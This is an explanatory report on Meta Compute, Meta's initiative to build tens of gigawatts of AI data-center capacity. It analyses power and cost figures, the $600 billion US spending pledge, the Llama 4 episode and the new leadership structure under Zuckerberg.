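# Meta Compute: Meta's AI infrastructure initiative

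## What Meta Compute is and how AI data centers are measured

Meta Compute is the organisation within Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, that plans, builds and runs the company's data centers for artificial intelligence (AI). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, announced it as a "top-level" initiative on 12 January 2026, according to Axios' *Meta launches new "Meta Compute" initiative to build AI infrastructure* (2026). It provides compute, the processing capacity available for training and running AI models. Zuckerberg stated its goal in gigawatts of electric power, with tens planned this decade and hundreds or more over time. This added to an earlier pledge to invest $600 billion in the United States by 2028. Like Amazon, Google and Microsoft, Meta was already a hyperscaler, a company that builds and runs very large data centers. It owned and operated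 32 of them in April 2026, according to Meta's *Infrastructure Explained* (2026).

### Why an advertising company needs compute

Meta (2026) reported revenue of $201 billion for 2025, nearly all of it from advertising. Choosing which ad to show takes a lot of computation. The company's systems rank thousands of ads within milliseconds and process millions of candidates a second, according to Meta's *From User Sequences to Scaling Laws* (2026).

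The feeds need compute for a similar reason. Facebook used to rank posts from a person's friends, typically a few hundred people. According to Meta's (2025) history of its infrastructure, short videos changed this in the late 2010s because the system now had to choose from every uploaded video for each viewer. Meta's engineers turned each video into a list of numbers, so that similar videos have similar numbers, and trained models to predict from a viewer's past clicks what that person would watch next. GPUs (graphics processing units) suit this kind of arithmetic because they do thousands of calculations at once. The CPU, the general-purpose processor in any computer, is much slower at it. Nvidia makes most of the GPUs that AI companies use.

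More compute also makes the ads predictably more effective. Meta found that the accuracy of its ad-ranking models rises with the logarithm of the compute behind them, so each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying the compute by the same factor. If doubling the compute produces one such gain, ten gains require about a thousand times as much. Meta credits the new ranking design, together with other changes to its models, with 6% more conversions (purchases and other actions that advertisers pay for) on Instagram and 3% more on Facebook. Those are large increases for a $201 billion business, but they don't isolate the effect of extra compute.

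AI assistants add a second kind of demand, which recurs with every question. The June instalment of Meta's *Infrastructure Explained* (2026) gives the example of a visitor to a city who asks the Meta AI app aloud for vegan restaurants. The app turns the speech into text and a language model generates an answer, which together take billions of calculations over a few seconds.

Meta also uses its compute to train new models, which is the job of Meta Superintelligence Labs, a division it founded in June 2025. The division gets most of the added capacity, according to *Meta Compute*, an analysis by Eliahou Ontiveros, Kan and Brookhart (2026) for the research firm SemiAnalysis. The analysts attribute Meta's strong returns on AI chips so far to the ad and feed systems, so the biggest share of new compute goes to the use with the least proven income.

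### From the grid connection to the chip

Electricity arrives at a data center over high-voltage lines and passes through a substation, where transformers lower the voltage. Rows of generators, usually diesel, stand beside the buildings in case the main supply fails, and batteries cover the gap until the generators start. Almost all the power ends up as heat, so large cooling units with fans sit on the roof or along the walls. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks these sites, estimates a data center's power partly by counting the fans visible in satellite images, as its *Methodology* explains.

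Inside a data center, chips sit in servers, which are mounted in racks. Meta described a six-rack unit whose middle two racks hold 72 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs and consume about 140 kilowatts. The other four hold cooling equipment, because Meta's older buildings have no built-in liquid cooling and air alone could not remove the heat. The halls also contain CPUs, storage and Meta's custom chips.

A network joins the racks into a cluster, a set of chips that can work on one job. Si, Balaji and colleagues (2025), in *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs*, report that in a Meta cluster the delay on a message between two GPUs was 7 times as long between racks in the same zone of a building as within a rack, 15 times as long between zones and 30 times as long between buildings.

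GPUs use less than half of the electricity that enters an AI data center. From the specifications of Nvidia's systems, Epoch AI estimates that a server draws 1.53 times the power of its GPUs, all the computing equipment draws 1.14 times the power of the servers, and the whole site draws 1.4 times the power of the computing equipment. The site therefore draws about 2.44 times the power of its GPUs. At peak, about 41% of the site's power goes to the GPUs, 30% to the rest of the computing equipment, and 29% to cooling, lighting and electrical losses.

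### Training and inference

Training makes a model, and inference runs the finished model to answer users. A model is essentially a very large set of numbers. Training repeatedly feeds it examples, measures its errors and adjusts the numbers slightly. This takes too much computation for a few chips. A run that occupies 100,000 GPUs for three months would take a single GPU 25,000 years.

The GPUs also have to synchronize their work. Each processes its share of the data or the model, and then they exchange results before any of them can continue. Meta's *Training GEM at LLM Scale* (2026), which describes how the company trains its main advertising model on several thousand GPUs, gives a formula in which the length of a step equals the time the slowest GPU takes for both calculation and communication. If 9,999 GPUs finish in one second and one needs 1.3 seconds, the step takes 1.3 seconds and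 the other 9,999 sit idle for 0.3 seconds.

In AI training, a failed part is worse than a slow one because it can halt the entire cluster, and engineers must then restart the job from the last saved copy. When a server fails while handling a web request, by contrast, another machine can retry it. If each GPU failed once every five years on average, a cluster of 100,000 would have a failure about every 26 minutes. Meta reports that its first large language model runs grew from 128 GPUs to 4,000 within weeks, and that it and its partners later cut the rate of interruptions roughly fiftyfold.

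Inference is easier to spread across many sites than training. A large model may need several GPUs to answer one question, but separate questions can be processed independently. Training works better with capacity in one place, or at least in neighbouring buildings, as at Prometheus, Meta's first gigawatt-scale cluster. A gigawatt spread across twenty leased halls is therefore not interchangeable with a gigawatt on one campus, though both add the same amount to a company's total.

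### What a gigawatt measures

A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts of power, the rate at which a site uses electricity. Energy is power multiplied by time, so a site that draws one gigawatt all year (8,760 hours) uses 8,760 gigawatt-hours, or 8.76 terawatt-hours.

The average American household uses about 10,500 kilowatt-hours of electricity a year, according to *Energy use in homes* from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA). At that rate, one gigawatt supplied continuously for a year matches the use of about 834,000 homes. The number is lower in Louisiana, where Meta is building its largest campus. Residential customers there bought an average of 14,774 kilowatt-hours in 2022, the most of any state in EIA's *How much electricity does an American home use?*, so a gigawatt matches only about 593,000 homes.

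Both numbers are based on the site running at full capacity all year. Epoch AI estimates that average consumption is typically 60–80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance, which lowers the national comparison to about 500,000–670,000 homes.

Analysts measure computing capacity separately, by converting each chip's rated speed into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (a 2022 model) that would match it. Epoch AI estimates that 824 megawatts of computing equipment at a data center OpenAI uses in Abilene, Texas, provides about 1.02 million H100-equivalents, or 1.24 million per gigawatt. Newer chips do more computing per watt, so the ratio changes with each generation, and two sites with equal power can differ considerably in computing capacity.

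H100-equivalents measure only theoretical peak speed. When Meta trained its advertising model, it got 20–25% of that peak out of its GPUs, even after doubling its efficiency. In principle, Meta could gain as much usable computing power from better software as from another building.

### Planned, contracted and operating capacity

News reports use "gigawatt" for at least four different quantities, which can differ widely for the same site. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) lists Hyperion, Meta's campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana, at 7 GW. Meta had said it could grow to 5 GW. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) projects 1.63 GW for 2028. These figures don't necessarily conflict, since they cover different stages of the project and different equipment.

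- Planned capacity is what a company intends a site to reach, sometimes with no date attached. It costs little to announce.
- Contracted capacity is what a company has signed for, often in buildings that other firms own and may not have finished. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues count over 5 GW of such deals by Meta in the first half of 2026 alone, excluding the data centers it builds itself.
- Total site power is everything a facility can draw, cooling and losses included.
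- Operating IT power is what the chips, storage and network equipment can draw today. "IT power" leaves out cooling and other overhead.

The ratio of total site power to IT power is fairly predictable. At an earlier stage of the Abilene site, Epoch AI recorded 288 megawatts of total power and 206 megawatts of IT power, a ratio of 1.4. Epoch AI uses a default ratio of 1.2 for hyperscalers, which tend to cool more efficiently.

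The gap between plans and operation is much harder to predict. Uptime Institute expects only half of the large projects announced since 2021 to go ahead and half of those to reach their intended size, and concludes that 25% of the planned power will be in active use. That estimate is probably too low because it leaves out sites that open at part of their planned size. Most of the power proposed in 2025 also belongs to developers who build for tenants, many of whom have less cash than Meta. Still, some discount seems right for any figure based on an announcement.

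Operating IT power is the strictest of the four measures, but it is usually an outside estimate too. Epoch AI ranked an Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which serves the AI company Anthropic, as the largest operating AI data center it tracked in November 2026, at 1,037 megawatts. Epoch AI estimates that its figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, which gives a range of about 740 to 1,450 megawatts for this site.

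Zuckerberg's "tens of gigawatts" could mean total site power or IT power, and may or may not include rented capacity. If total site power is 1.4 times IT power, 10 GW of site power is about 7 GW of IT power. The goal is very large under any of these readings. The 96 AI data centers in Epoch AI's database have a combined 15.1 GW of IT power, and Epoch AI estimates that they hold nearly half of the world's AI compute.

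### Capital expenditure, depreciation and free cash flow

Building a gigawatt of IT power costs about $38 billion, by the estimate in Epoch AI's cost model: $26 billion for servers and networking, $12 billion for land, buildings and power equipment. This is capital expenditure, money spent on assets that last for years. Accountants do not subtract it from profit all at once. They spread it over the asset's expected life, and the yearly charge is depreciation. Free cash flow ignores the spreading: it is the cash that a business generates from its operations minus capital expenditure in the same period. (Meta also subtracts principal payments on finance leases, which are long rentals that resemble purchases on credit.)

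Suppose a company pays $550,000 in cash for a server and writes it off over 5.5 years, the period Meta (2025) adopted for certain servers and network equipment. Suppose also that the server brings in $150,000 a year after electricity and other running costs but before taxes.

| Period | Cash from operations | Capital expenditure | Free cash flow | Depreciation | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
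| Year 1 | $150,000 | $550,000 | −$400,000 | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| Each of years 2 to 5 | $150,000 | $0 | $150,000 | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| Last half-year | $75,000 | $0 | $75,000 | $50,000 | $25,000 |
| Whole life | $825,000 | $550,000 | $275,000 | $550,000 | $275,000 |

Profit and free cash flow add up to the same total over the server's whole life, but in year 1 profit is positive and free cash flow is negative. A company that buys more servers each year than the year before can stay in a similar position for a long time. In the second quarter of 2026, Meta generated $31.86 billion of cash from operations and spent $31.08 billion on capital expenditure, leaving free cash flow of $784 million (Meta, 2026).

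Depreciation also depends on how long a company expects its equipment to last. When Meta lengthened its estimate to 5.5 years in January 2025, it expected the change to cut that year's depreciation by about $2.9 billion. This raises profit before tax by the same amount but does not change the cash already spent on the servers. If the chips become obsolete sooner, Meta will still have to record the postponed depreciation.

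## How Meta came to plan on this scale, 2025

### Five data centers become one cluster

Before Meta planned gigawatt campuses, it outgrew its existing data center buildings. In late 2023 it built two clusters of about 24,000 H100 GPUs each. Each cluster used all the power available in one building, usually the low tens of megawatts. The clusters were among the largest in the world that year, according to Meta (2025), but the company's researchers kept finding that more training compute produced better language models, so they wanted a cluster several times as large.

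No single building could power a cluster this large, and a new campus takes years to build. SemiAnalysis reports that Meta broke ground in Louisiana at the end of 2024, and Meta expected the cluster there to come online from 2028. So Meta's engineers turned to existing sites, which usually have five or more identical buildings. They emptied five buildings at one site and within months had connected 129,000 H100s there as a single cluster. That is about 26,000 GPUs per building, only slightly more than the 24,000 that had filled one building before, so nearly all of the increase came from connecting buildings.

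Yee Jiun Song, a vice president of engineering at Meta, described the work at a conference in September 2025. The five data centers were serving Meta's users at the time, and Song's teams had to shut them down quickly without a noticeable outage. *Meta Deploys Nvidia Clusters Across Five Data Centers* (Oladimeji, 2025) reports that the teams redesigned the loading docks, built robots to move the 1,000-pound racks and found a way to ship them without crates. They also quadrupled the amount of networking in the buildings and dug trenches to link them.

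Meta needed the extra networking because some GPUs that worked together were now up to 3 kilometres apart, according to ZenML's *Scaling AI Network Infrastructure for Large Language Model Training*. In the network Meta had used for Llama 3, its previous generation of language models, the links between zones of a building could carry about 14% of the traffic that the GPUs could send at once. Si and colleagues report that Meta raised this to about 36% and used the same ratio between buildings. Meta also rewrote the software that moves data among GPUs, which made training steps up to 12% faster and cut the startup time for a job on 96,000 GPUs by a factor of up to 11.

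Accounts differ on when this happened. Converge Digest's *AI Infrastructure Summit* (2025) dates the cluster to 2023, but Meta's own history places it after the two clusters of late 2023. Meta trained Llama 4, released in April 2025, on a five-building cluster of more than 100,000 GPUs, almost certainly this one. So the conversion probably took place in 2024.

Meta could not repeat this many times. Song called taking down a working data center extremely expensive, and each conversion removes capacity from the services that earn the company's money. A site of this type also has only a small fraction of a gigawatt. If "low tens of megawatts" means 20 to 40 per building, the five buildings together had 100 to 200 megawatts.

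### Llama 4 and Meta Superintelligence Labs

The new cluster did not produce a leading model. Meta promoted Llama 4 with a high score on LMArena, a site where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The researcher Nathan Lambert pointed out in Interconnects' *Llama 4* that the score, 1417, belonged to an experimental chat version that differed from the released model. LMArena changed its policies and said Meta should have made this clearer. The released version ranked just ahead of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, according to FastML. Users also complained about weak coding and poor answers to very long prompts. VentureBeat reported that Meta blamed bugs.

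Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave a harsher account as he left the company. He told the Financial Times, in an interview that The Decoder summarised, that "results were fudged a little bit" because the team had used different models for different benchmarks. According to LeCun, Zuckerberg lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the whole generative AI organisation. LeCun was not a neutral witness, since he was leaving to found his own AI company and considered language models a dead end on the way to superintelligence. But LMArena's statement supports him on the benchmarks.

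One of the largest clusters in the world had trained a model that disappointed many of its users. This showed that compute alone was not enough, though the extra compute may still have helped, since a smaller cluster might have produced a worse model. Meta responded by replacing the people in charge and planning for far more compute.

Meta founded Meta Superintelligence Labs in June 2025. Zuckerberg put Alexandr Wang in charge after Meta invested $15 billion in Wang's company, Scale AI, which supplies data for training models. Wang also became LeCun's manager, according to *Ex-Meta AI Chief Slams New Boss as ‘Young’ and ‘Inexperienced’* (Small, 2026). Meta reported that its spending on stakes in companies without publicly traded shares rose from $10 million in the first nine months of 2024 to $18.3 billion in the same months of 2025 (Meta, 2025).

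The lab recruited researchers from OpenAI and other rivals. Meta also hired Daniel Gross, an investor and the former chief executive of Safe Superintelligence, a start-up he had founded with OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. Gross later took charge of planning Meta's long-term compute needs.

On 14 July 2025, Zuckerberg announced that Meta would spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers for the new lab. He promised the lab "by far the greatest compute per researcher", according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta to invest ‘hundreds of billions’ in new multi-gigawatt AI data centers* (2025). The promise was partly a recruiting pitch. A company can raise compute per researcher by building more data centers or by hiring fewer researchers, and Zuckerberg wanted an "elite, talent-dense team", Fortune (2025) reported.

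Meta planned two clusters. Prometheus, in Ohio, would have one gigawatt of power and start up in 2026. Hyperion, in Louisiana, would be able to grow to five gigawatts. By the rough estimate above, Prometheus would have five to ten times the power of the five converted buildings.

SemiAnalysis judged that month that OpenAI had more total compute than Meta, and saw Hyperion as Meta's attempt to close the gap. It also judged that OpenAI's advantage was becoming more useful because of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. Much of that work can run at separate sites without constant synchronization, so a company can combine capacity spread around the country.

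### Zuckerberg's case for building early

In July 2025, Meta's chief financial officer, Susan Li, expected capital expenditure to grow by about as many dollars in 2026 as in 2025. By October she expected the increase to be "notably larger". Zuckerberg defended the increase on the earnings call of 29 October (Meta, *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call*, 2025).

Zuckerberg's argument started from uncertainty about when superintelligence, AI that surpasses people at most intellectual work, would arrive. Some people expected it within a few years, others in five, seven or more. He wanted enough capacity for Meta to be ready to use superintelligence on the earliest of these dates. If it came later, Meta would put the spare compute into its feeds and ads, which he said were "compute-starved" and could use much more at a profit. Meta could also sell capacity to other companies, which it had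 not yet done, though outsiders were asking almost every week.

In his prepared remarks on the call, Zuckerberg said that in the worst case Meta would slow new construction until it had grown into what it had built. When an analyst asked about the effect on earnings, he conceded that there would be "some loss and depreciation" if Meta had built a couple of years too early. He had been blunter in September. Smith (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta 'misspending a couple of hundred billion'*, quotes him as saying that misspending a couple of hundred billion would be "very unfortunate", but that building too slowly was the greater risk. He gave the example of a company that plans for superintelligence in five years and sees it become possible in three.

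Epoch AI estimates that the servers and networking for one gigawatt cost $26 billion. If, in the worst case, they sit idle for the first two years of their 5.5-year useful life, Meta loses roughly 36% of their value, or $9.5 billion. Ten idle gigawatts would cost about $95 billion. The true loss is probably higher, because after two years the chips would have to compete with newer, more efficient ones. Buildings and power equipment hold their value better.

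If superintelligence takes longer than expected, selling surplus compute is Meta's weakest fallback, because other AI companies may cut back at the same time, which would lower the price of compute. Using the compute for ads is a stronger fallback. Li reported that a new ad-ranking model, which uses more compute and data, had raised conversions on Instagram by more than 2% in tests. But such gains diminish as compute grows, so it's unclear how many gigawatts the ad systems could use before the returns stopped covering the cost. Zuckerberg also thought it was too early to know the profit margins on Meta's new AI products.

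Slowing down would only save money that Meta had not yet committed. Li's answer was to prepare sites in stages, so that Meta could add buildings and servers quickly if needed, and to use partnerships that gave it options on future capacity. This is less risky than buying everything up front, though the options aren't free.

Meta's shares fell 9% in after-hours trading, which Axios' *Meta shares sink on rising AI costs* (2025) attributed to higher spending on AI infrastructure in 2025. But Meta had raised its range for 2025 only slightly, from $66–72 billion to $70–72 billion. The outlook for 2026 probably worried investors more, since Li also expected total expenses to grow significantly faster than in 2025.

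Expenses were already growing faster than revenue. In the third quarter, expenses rose 32% from a year earlier and revenue rose 26%, while free cash flow fell from $15.5 billion to $10.6 billion. Net income dropped 83%, but mostly because of a one-time, non-cash tax charge, so the drop is a less likely reason for the fall in the shares. When a JP Morgan analyst asked whether Meta had a target for its cash holdings, Li did not give one.

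### The $600 billion pledge

On 4 September 2025, Donald Trump hosted technology executives at a White House dinner and asked Mark Zuckerberg, who sat next to him, how much Meta would spend over the next few years. Zuckerberg answered "something like, I don't know, at least $600 billion" in the United States through 2028. A microphone later picked up Zuckerberg apologizing to Trump and saying, "I wasn't sure what number you wanted to go with."

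The remark sounded as though Zuckerberg had picked a figure to please the president, and the setting added to that impression. Guests took turns praising Trump, according to Axios' *Big Tech elite lavish praise on Trump at White House dinner* (2025), and many had already promised large investments in the country. Zuckerberg gave a different explanation on Threads, Meta's text-based social network, in a post quoted in Engadget's *Zuckerberg caught on hot mic telling Trump 'I wasn't sure'*. He said he had briefed Trump on Meta's possible spending through 2028 and through the end of the decade, did not know which figure Trump was asking about, and gave the lower one. He added that Meta might well invest more.

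Li explained the figure five days after the dinner, at a Goldman Sachs conference on 9 September (Meta, 2025). She called it the "total envelope" of Meta's planned US investment from 2025 through 2028. According to Business News Orange County's *Meta details $600 billion US investment pledge* (2025), it covered all of Meta's US data center plans and everything the company would spend to support its US business, including the people it hires. TheCFO's *Meta CFO clarifies Mark Zuckerberg’s $600bn AI investment* also lists operating costs. Li said Meta had no "perfect crystal ball" and that this was its best current view of what it would spend.

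The $600 billion includes staff and other operating costs, so it is closer to a forecast of Meta's total spending in the United States than to a construction budget. Li's explanation also makes Zuckerberg's version of the dinner more believable, since Meta evidently had some estimate of this kind, but she explained the figure only after it was public.

Meta formalized the pledge in a post on 7 November 2025, *How Meta's Data Centers Drive Economic Growth Across the US*. It committed "over $600 billion in the US by 2028" to AI technology, infrastructure and a larger workforce. The post gives no starting year, yearly amounts or split between data centers and wages. Engadget's *Meta says it will invest $600 billion in the US* called it "light on specifics". Most of the post's other numbers concern work already done or under way, such as $20 billion of business for subcontractors. Its deadline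 is also looser than the "through 2028" that Zuckerberg and Li had both given, since "by 2028" could mean before that year begins.

### What the pledge would require

Meta's worldwide capital expenditure was about $72 billion in 2025, and the midpoint of its range for 2026 is $140 billion. If the $600 billion pledge covers only capital expenditure from the start of 2025 to the end of 2028, and Meta spends all of it in the United States, the first two years contribute $212 billion. That leaves $388 billion for 2027 and 2028, or an average of $194 billion a year, 39% more than in 2026. Meta would reach $600 billion if its spending grew by 24% a year after 2026. If spending stayed at $140 billion a year, the total would be only $492 billion.

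If the count starts in 2026, it excludes the $72 billion from 2025, and Meta would have to spend $230 billion in each of the last two years. If the deadline is the start of 2028, Meta would have to spend the whole remainder in 2027, which is $388 billion if 2025 counts and $460 billion if it doesn't. Spending $460 billion in one year seems implausible, since it is more than three times the 2026 level.

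Li's wider definition makes the pledge far easier to meet. *Notes and thoughts on Meta and Microsoft discussion at GS Communicopia*, from the investment newsletter MBI Deep Dives, estimates that Meta's operating costs will total $450–500 billion from 2025 through 2028. This excludes depreciation, which would count the same servers twice. If three quarters of those costs arise in the United States, the US share is about $350 billion. That leaves $250 billion of the pledge for capital expenditure, or a little over $60 billion a year.

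The table compares the two definitions. It spreads the $350 billion evenly, at $87.5 billion a year, and still counts all capital expenditure as US spending.

| Period counted | Capital expenditure needed if nothing else counts | Capital expenditure needed if US operating costs count |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 through 2028 | $194 billion a year in 2027 and 2028 | $19 billion a year in 2027 and 2028 |
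| 2026 through 2028 | $230 billion a year in 2027 and 2028 | $99 billion a year in 2027 and 2028 |
| 2025 through 2027 | $388 billion in 2027 | $126 billion in 2027 |
| 2026 through 2027 | $460 billion in 2027 | $285 billion in 2027 |

Li's description matches the first row and the last column. On that reading, Meta could cut its capital expenditure by more than 80% after 2026 and still keep the pledge. If operating costs count toward the pledge, Meta would have to spend more than in 2026 under only one of the four periods.

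These results depend on the newsletter's estimate, which looks reasonable. Meta's costs without depreciation were $69 billion in the first nine months of 2025. At that rate, four years of costs would total about $370 billion, so the estimate of $450–500 billion implies only moderate growth. Counting share-based pay is more debatable, because it made up about a fifth of the 2025 costs and uses no cash when Meta grants the shares. If a fifth of the $350 billion is excluded, Meta would need about $54 billion of capital expenditure in each of 2027 and 2028, still well below the 2026 level.

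Meta's worldwide capital expenditure is only a rough proxy for progress on the pledge. It includes servers and buildings in other countries, but it excludes American wages and the capacity Meta rents from cloud providers, which the company records as an expense.

Joint ventures complicate the count further. In October 2025, Meta announced one with the investment firm Blue Owl for its Louisiana data center. Li said the construction costs would no longer appear in Meta's capital expenditure, and that Meta would record its 20% share elsewhere in its cash flow statement. Her definition doesn't specify whether the $600 billion includes Blue Owl's 80% or purchases like the Scale AI stake.

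Even so, Meta has a wide margin for meeting the wider pledge. If capital expenditure stays at $140 billion a year through 2028 and US operating costs total $350 billion, Meta would reach $600 billion with only about half of its capital expenditure in the United States.

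## The announcement of January 2026

### What Zuckerberg wrote

By the end of 2025, Meta had promised a sum of money and named two large clusters, but it had not said how much capacity it wanted in total. Zuckerberg gave a figure on 12 January 2026 in a short series of posts on Threads, and also posted the statement on Facebook.

Zuckerberg announced Meta Compute as a top-level initiative. Its goal was to build "tens of gigawatts this decade" and eventually "hundreds of gigawatts or more". He expected Meta's approach to engineering, investment and partnerships to become a strategic advantage. He put Santosh Janardhan, Meta's head of infrastructure, and Daniel Gross in charge and specified what each would run. Both would work closely with Dina Powell McCormick, who had just joined Meta as president and vice chairman. He said the initiative's purpose was to bring "personal superintelligence",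 his term for very capable AI that serves each individual user, to billions of people.

He gave no budget, headcount, list of sites or target for any particular year. He also didn't mention the $600 billion pledge.

### The gigawatt goal in numbers

Taken literally, "tens" of gigawatts means at least 20, which is more than the combined IT power of all the data centers in Epoch AI's database. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, 20 GW would cost $760 billion. If Zuckerberg meant total site power, including cooling, the computing equipment would need only about 14 GW and the cost would be about $540 billion.

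Meta would come close to 20 GW by the end of 2030 if it held its spending at the 2026 level, though that much capacity sounds out of reach for a company with $201 billion of revenue. At Epoch AI's price, the $140 billion midpoint of its 2026 capital expenditure range buys about 3.7 GW, which comes to about 18 GW over the five years from 2026 through 2030. The real yield would be lower because Meta also has to replace old servers and equip data centers for its ordinary services, but rented capacity and buildings that partners pay for would add gigawatts without adding to capital expenditure. So 20 GW looks difficult but plausible, while 30 GW would take about $230 billion a year.

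The longer-term part of the goal is much harder to treat as a plan. Two hundred gigawatts would cost $7.6 trillion at the same price per gigawatt, or about 38 times Meta's revenue in 2025. At 60–80% of capacity, the sites would use as much electricity as 100–133 million average American homes, and the United States has about 130 million households. Zuckerberg gave no date for this part, so nobody can show that Meta missed it. Investors and suppliers can learn little from it except that Meta doesn't expect to stop at tens of gigawatts.

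Fierce Network's *New Meta Compute initiative has lofty goals* named power, processors and model performance among the obstacles. Model performance matters because the spending will pay off only if people use Meta's models, and Llama 4 had disappointed many users nine months earlier.

### How the goal relates to the $600 billion pledge

The pledge, made two months before the announcement, was for dollars spent in the United States, including wages. The gigawatt goal is for power, has no geographical limit and runs to the end of the decade.

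Journalists immediately linked the new unit to the $600 billion. Axios noted that Meta had offered few details on how the money fitted into its long-term strategy, and saw the unit as a sign that Zuckerberg would be more closely involved in that strategy. Bloomberg, in a report syndicated in Deccan Chronicle as *Meta Hires Trump Ally Powell McCormick to Drive AI Buildout*, expected the new team to oversee the spending and raise more money. Both inferences are reasonable, but Zuckerberg did not explain how much capacity the $600 billion would buy.

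If Meta spent all $600 billion on AI data centers, it would get roughly 16 GW at Epoch AI's price. Under Li's wider definition, about $250 billion would be left for capital expenditure, enough for roughly 6 to 7 GW. In either case, Meta could keep the pledge in full and still fall short of 20 GW. The rest would have to come from spending in 2029 and 2030, sites abroad, or other companies' money.

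Some coverage overstated the pledge. The Bloomberg report described all $600 billion as infrastructure spending. In *Why Meta is positioning itself as an AI infrastructure giant* (Goldman, 2026), Rick Pederson of the investment firm Bow River Capital put the pledge at $600 billion over the next two years, on top of the roughly $70 billion Meta spent in 2025. That would average $300 billion a year, more than double the 2026 level.

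### Who does what

Janardhan remained responsible for the technical architecture, the software, the custom chip program, developer productivity, and building and running Meta's data centers and network. Before joining the company in 2009, he led database and storage teams at YouTube, Google and PayPal, according to Meta's *Santosh Janardhan*.

Gross took charge of a new group responsible for long-term capacity planning, supplier partnerships, industry analysis and business modeling. It must work out how much computing power Meta will need years from now, where to build it, and how to secure chips and energy that other companies also want. Gross had some experience of this on a small scale from before Meta hired him, when he and his fellow investor Nat Friedman assembled the Andromeda Cluster, more than 4,000 GPUs that they offered to their portfolio start-ups at below-market rates. The cluster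 that Meta made from five data centers had about 30 times as many GPUs.

Meta announced Powell McCormick's appointment the same day. Zuckerberg asked her to work with governments and "sovereigns" (in finance, states and their investment funds) to build and finance Meta's infrastructure. Meta also asked her to find new capital partners and check that its investments met their goals (Meta, 2026). She had spent 16 years at Goldman Sachs, where she ran the bank's business with sovereign investors, and had served as deputy national security adviser in Donald Trump's first term.

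Her political connections are unusually close. She worked in the George W. Bush and Trump administrations, and her husband, Dave McCormick, is a Republican senator. Trump publicly congratulated her on the day of the announcement. Fortune (2026) wrote in a profile that May that it was easy to see why Meta needed someone with decades in Washington and on Wall Street. Umesh Padval, an experienced investor, said in January that she could help the data center teams build faster by helping them get both money and approvals. She already had ties to Meta, having sat on its board until December 2025.

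The three jobs overlap. Janardhan designs Meta's own chips and Gross negotiates with the companies that sell chips to Meta, so Meta needs both of them to decide whether to make or buy. Gross also models what a project will earn, and the investors Powell McCormick finds will want to see that model. The Bloomberg report even described Gross's field as "capital strategy", where Zuckerberg had written "capacity strategy".

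### What was new

Most of Meta Compute existed before January 2026. Janardhan had taken over hardware, software, networks and data centers in 2022, as Business Insider reported at the time. Zuckerberg wrote that Janardhan would "continue" to lead them. Meta was already building in Ohio and Louisiana, and had brought in an outside investor, Blue Owl, to help pay for the Louisiana campus.

Gross's planning group, the post of president that Powell McCormick took, and the public target for company-wide capacity were all new. In July 2025 Zuckerberg had given capacities only for Prometheus and Hyperion.

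Janardhan and Gross also began reporting directly to Zuckerberg, and an organisation chart that The Information published after the announcement shows them among his direct reports. Powell McCormick reports to him too. The new reporting lines probably matter more than the new name, because neither Janardhan nor Gross is the other's boss and Zuckerberg has to settle their disagreements. For example, Gross might conclude that Meta needs three more gigawatts by 2028, while Janardhan answers that his teams can build only two. Axios described Zuckerberg as taking a more hands-on approach, which this structure more or less requires.

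### How commentators read it

Patrick Moorhead, chief analyst at Moor Insights and Strategy, found the announcement "kind of a head scratcher" at first. Meta had broken ground in Louisiana a year earlier, so it wasn't obvious why the company needed a new organisation for what it was already doing.

Zuckerberg may have been reorganising existing work so that its parts would fit together. TechRadar saw an attempt to treat power, land, equipment and networking as a single problem. Zuckerberg didn't mention land or grid connections, so this is an inference from the job descriptions, but planning them together makes practical sense because several generations of chips may come out while Meta builds a single campus. Meta wastes money if a late building leaves chips losing value in storage or if late chips leave a hall empty. It also has to estimate demand years before the models that will create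 it exist, and before January it had no publicly known group dedicated solely to that.

Lane Dilg, a former head of infrastructure policy at OpenAI and founder of the advisory firm Apeiro, thought Meta was "doubling down on infrastructure as an investment portfolio" and no longer treating it only as a cost. In her view, Meta treats data centers, GPUs and power contracts as assets, and competes with large investment firms as well as other hyperscalers. Zuckerberg's announcement gives this view some support. He named investment as a source of advantage, made Gross responsible for business modelling and had a banker work alongside the engineers. Gross was also recruiting people with backgrounds in commodities, energy and prediction markets. Goldman, the Fortune reporter, took this as a sign that Meta would hedge against swings in power and hardware prices.

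But hedging doesn't make a company an investment firm. Airlines hedge fuel prices because they need the fuel. An investor holds an asset for its return and sells it if something better turns up, whereas the only use Zuckerberg named for the compute in January was delivering superintelligence to Meta's own users. The January posts alone don't support Dilg's reading, though Dilg may have been early rather than wrong, since Zuckerberg had already talked about selling spare capacity in October 2025.

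Moorhead thought Zuckerberg was trying to assure investors and employees that Meta belonged with Microsoft, Google, Oracle, OpenAI and xAI. Pederson also saw a reply to market analysts who thought Meta was behind Google and OpenAI. The form of the announcement fits both explanations well, because Zuckerberg could have changed two reporting lines in an internal memo but chose to do it in public and include a very large number. Pederson thought the other hyperscalers probably had similar organisations. If he is right, the structure can't be the strategic advantage that Zuckerberg promised.

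The announcement was weak evidence of how serious Meta was, though, because it committed the company to no spending and the first deadline is years away. Fierce Network judged that the plan dwarfed Stargate, OpenAI's data center project, but it was comparing an intention with a project that already has buildings in Texas. Investors could learn more from Meta's capital expenditure range, which Li has to defend to analysts every quarter.

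Axios suggested that the new unit could also help Meta manage political and economic scrutiny as towns worried about electricity rates and water. Zuckerberg's posts offer little support for this, since they describe governments as partners in building and financing and don't mention local residents. Meta's separate announcement about Powell McCormick fits the suggestion better, because Meta gave her the task of helping to bring economic benefits to the communities where it operates.

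Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against the American housing market before 2008, responded most harshly, writing that day, "Watch ROIC crash." ROIC, or return on invested capital, is a company's yearly operating profit after tax divided by the money invested in the business. Burry complained that Meta had earned enormous profits without owning much heavy equipment and was now giving up that advantage.

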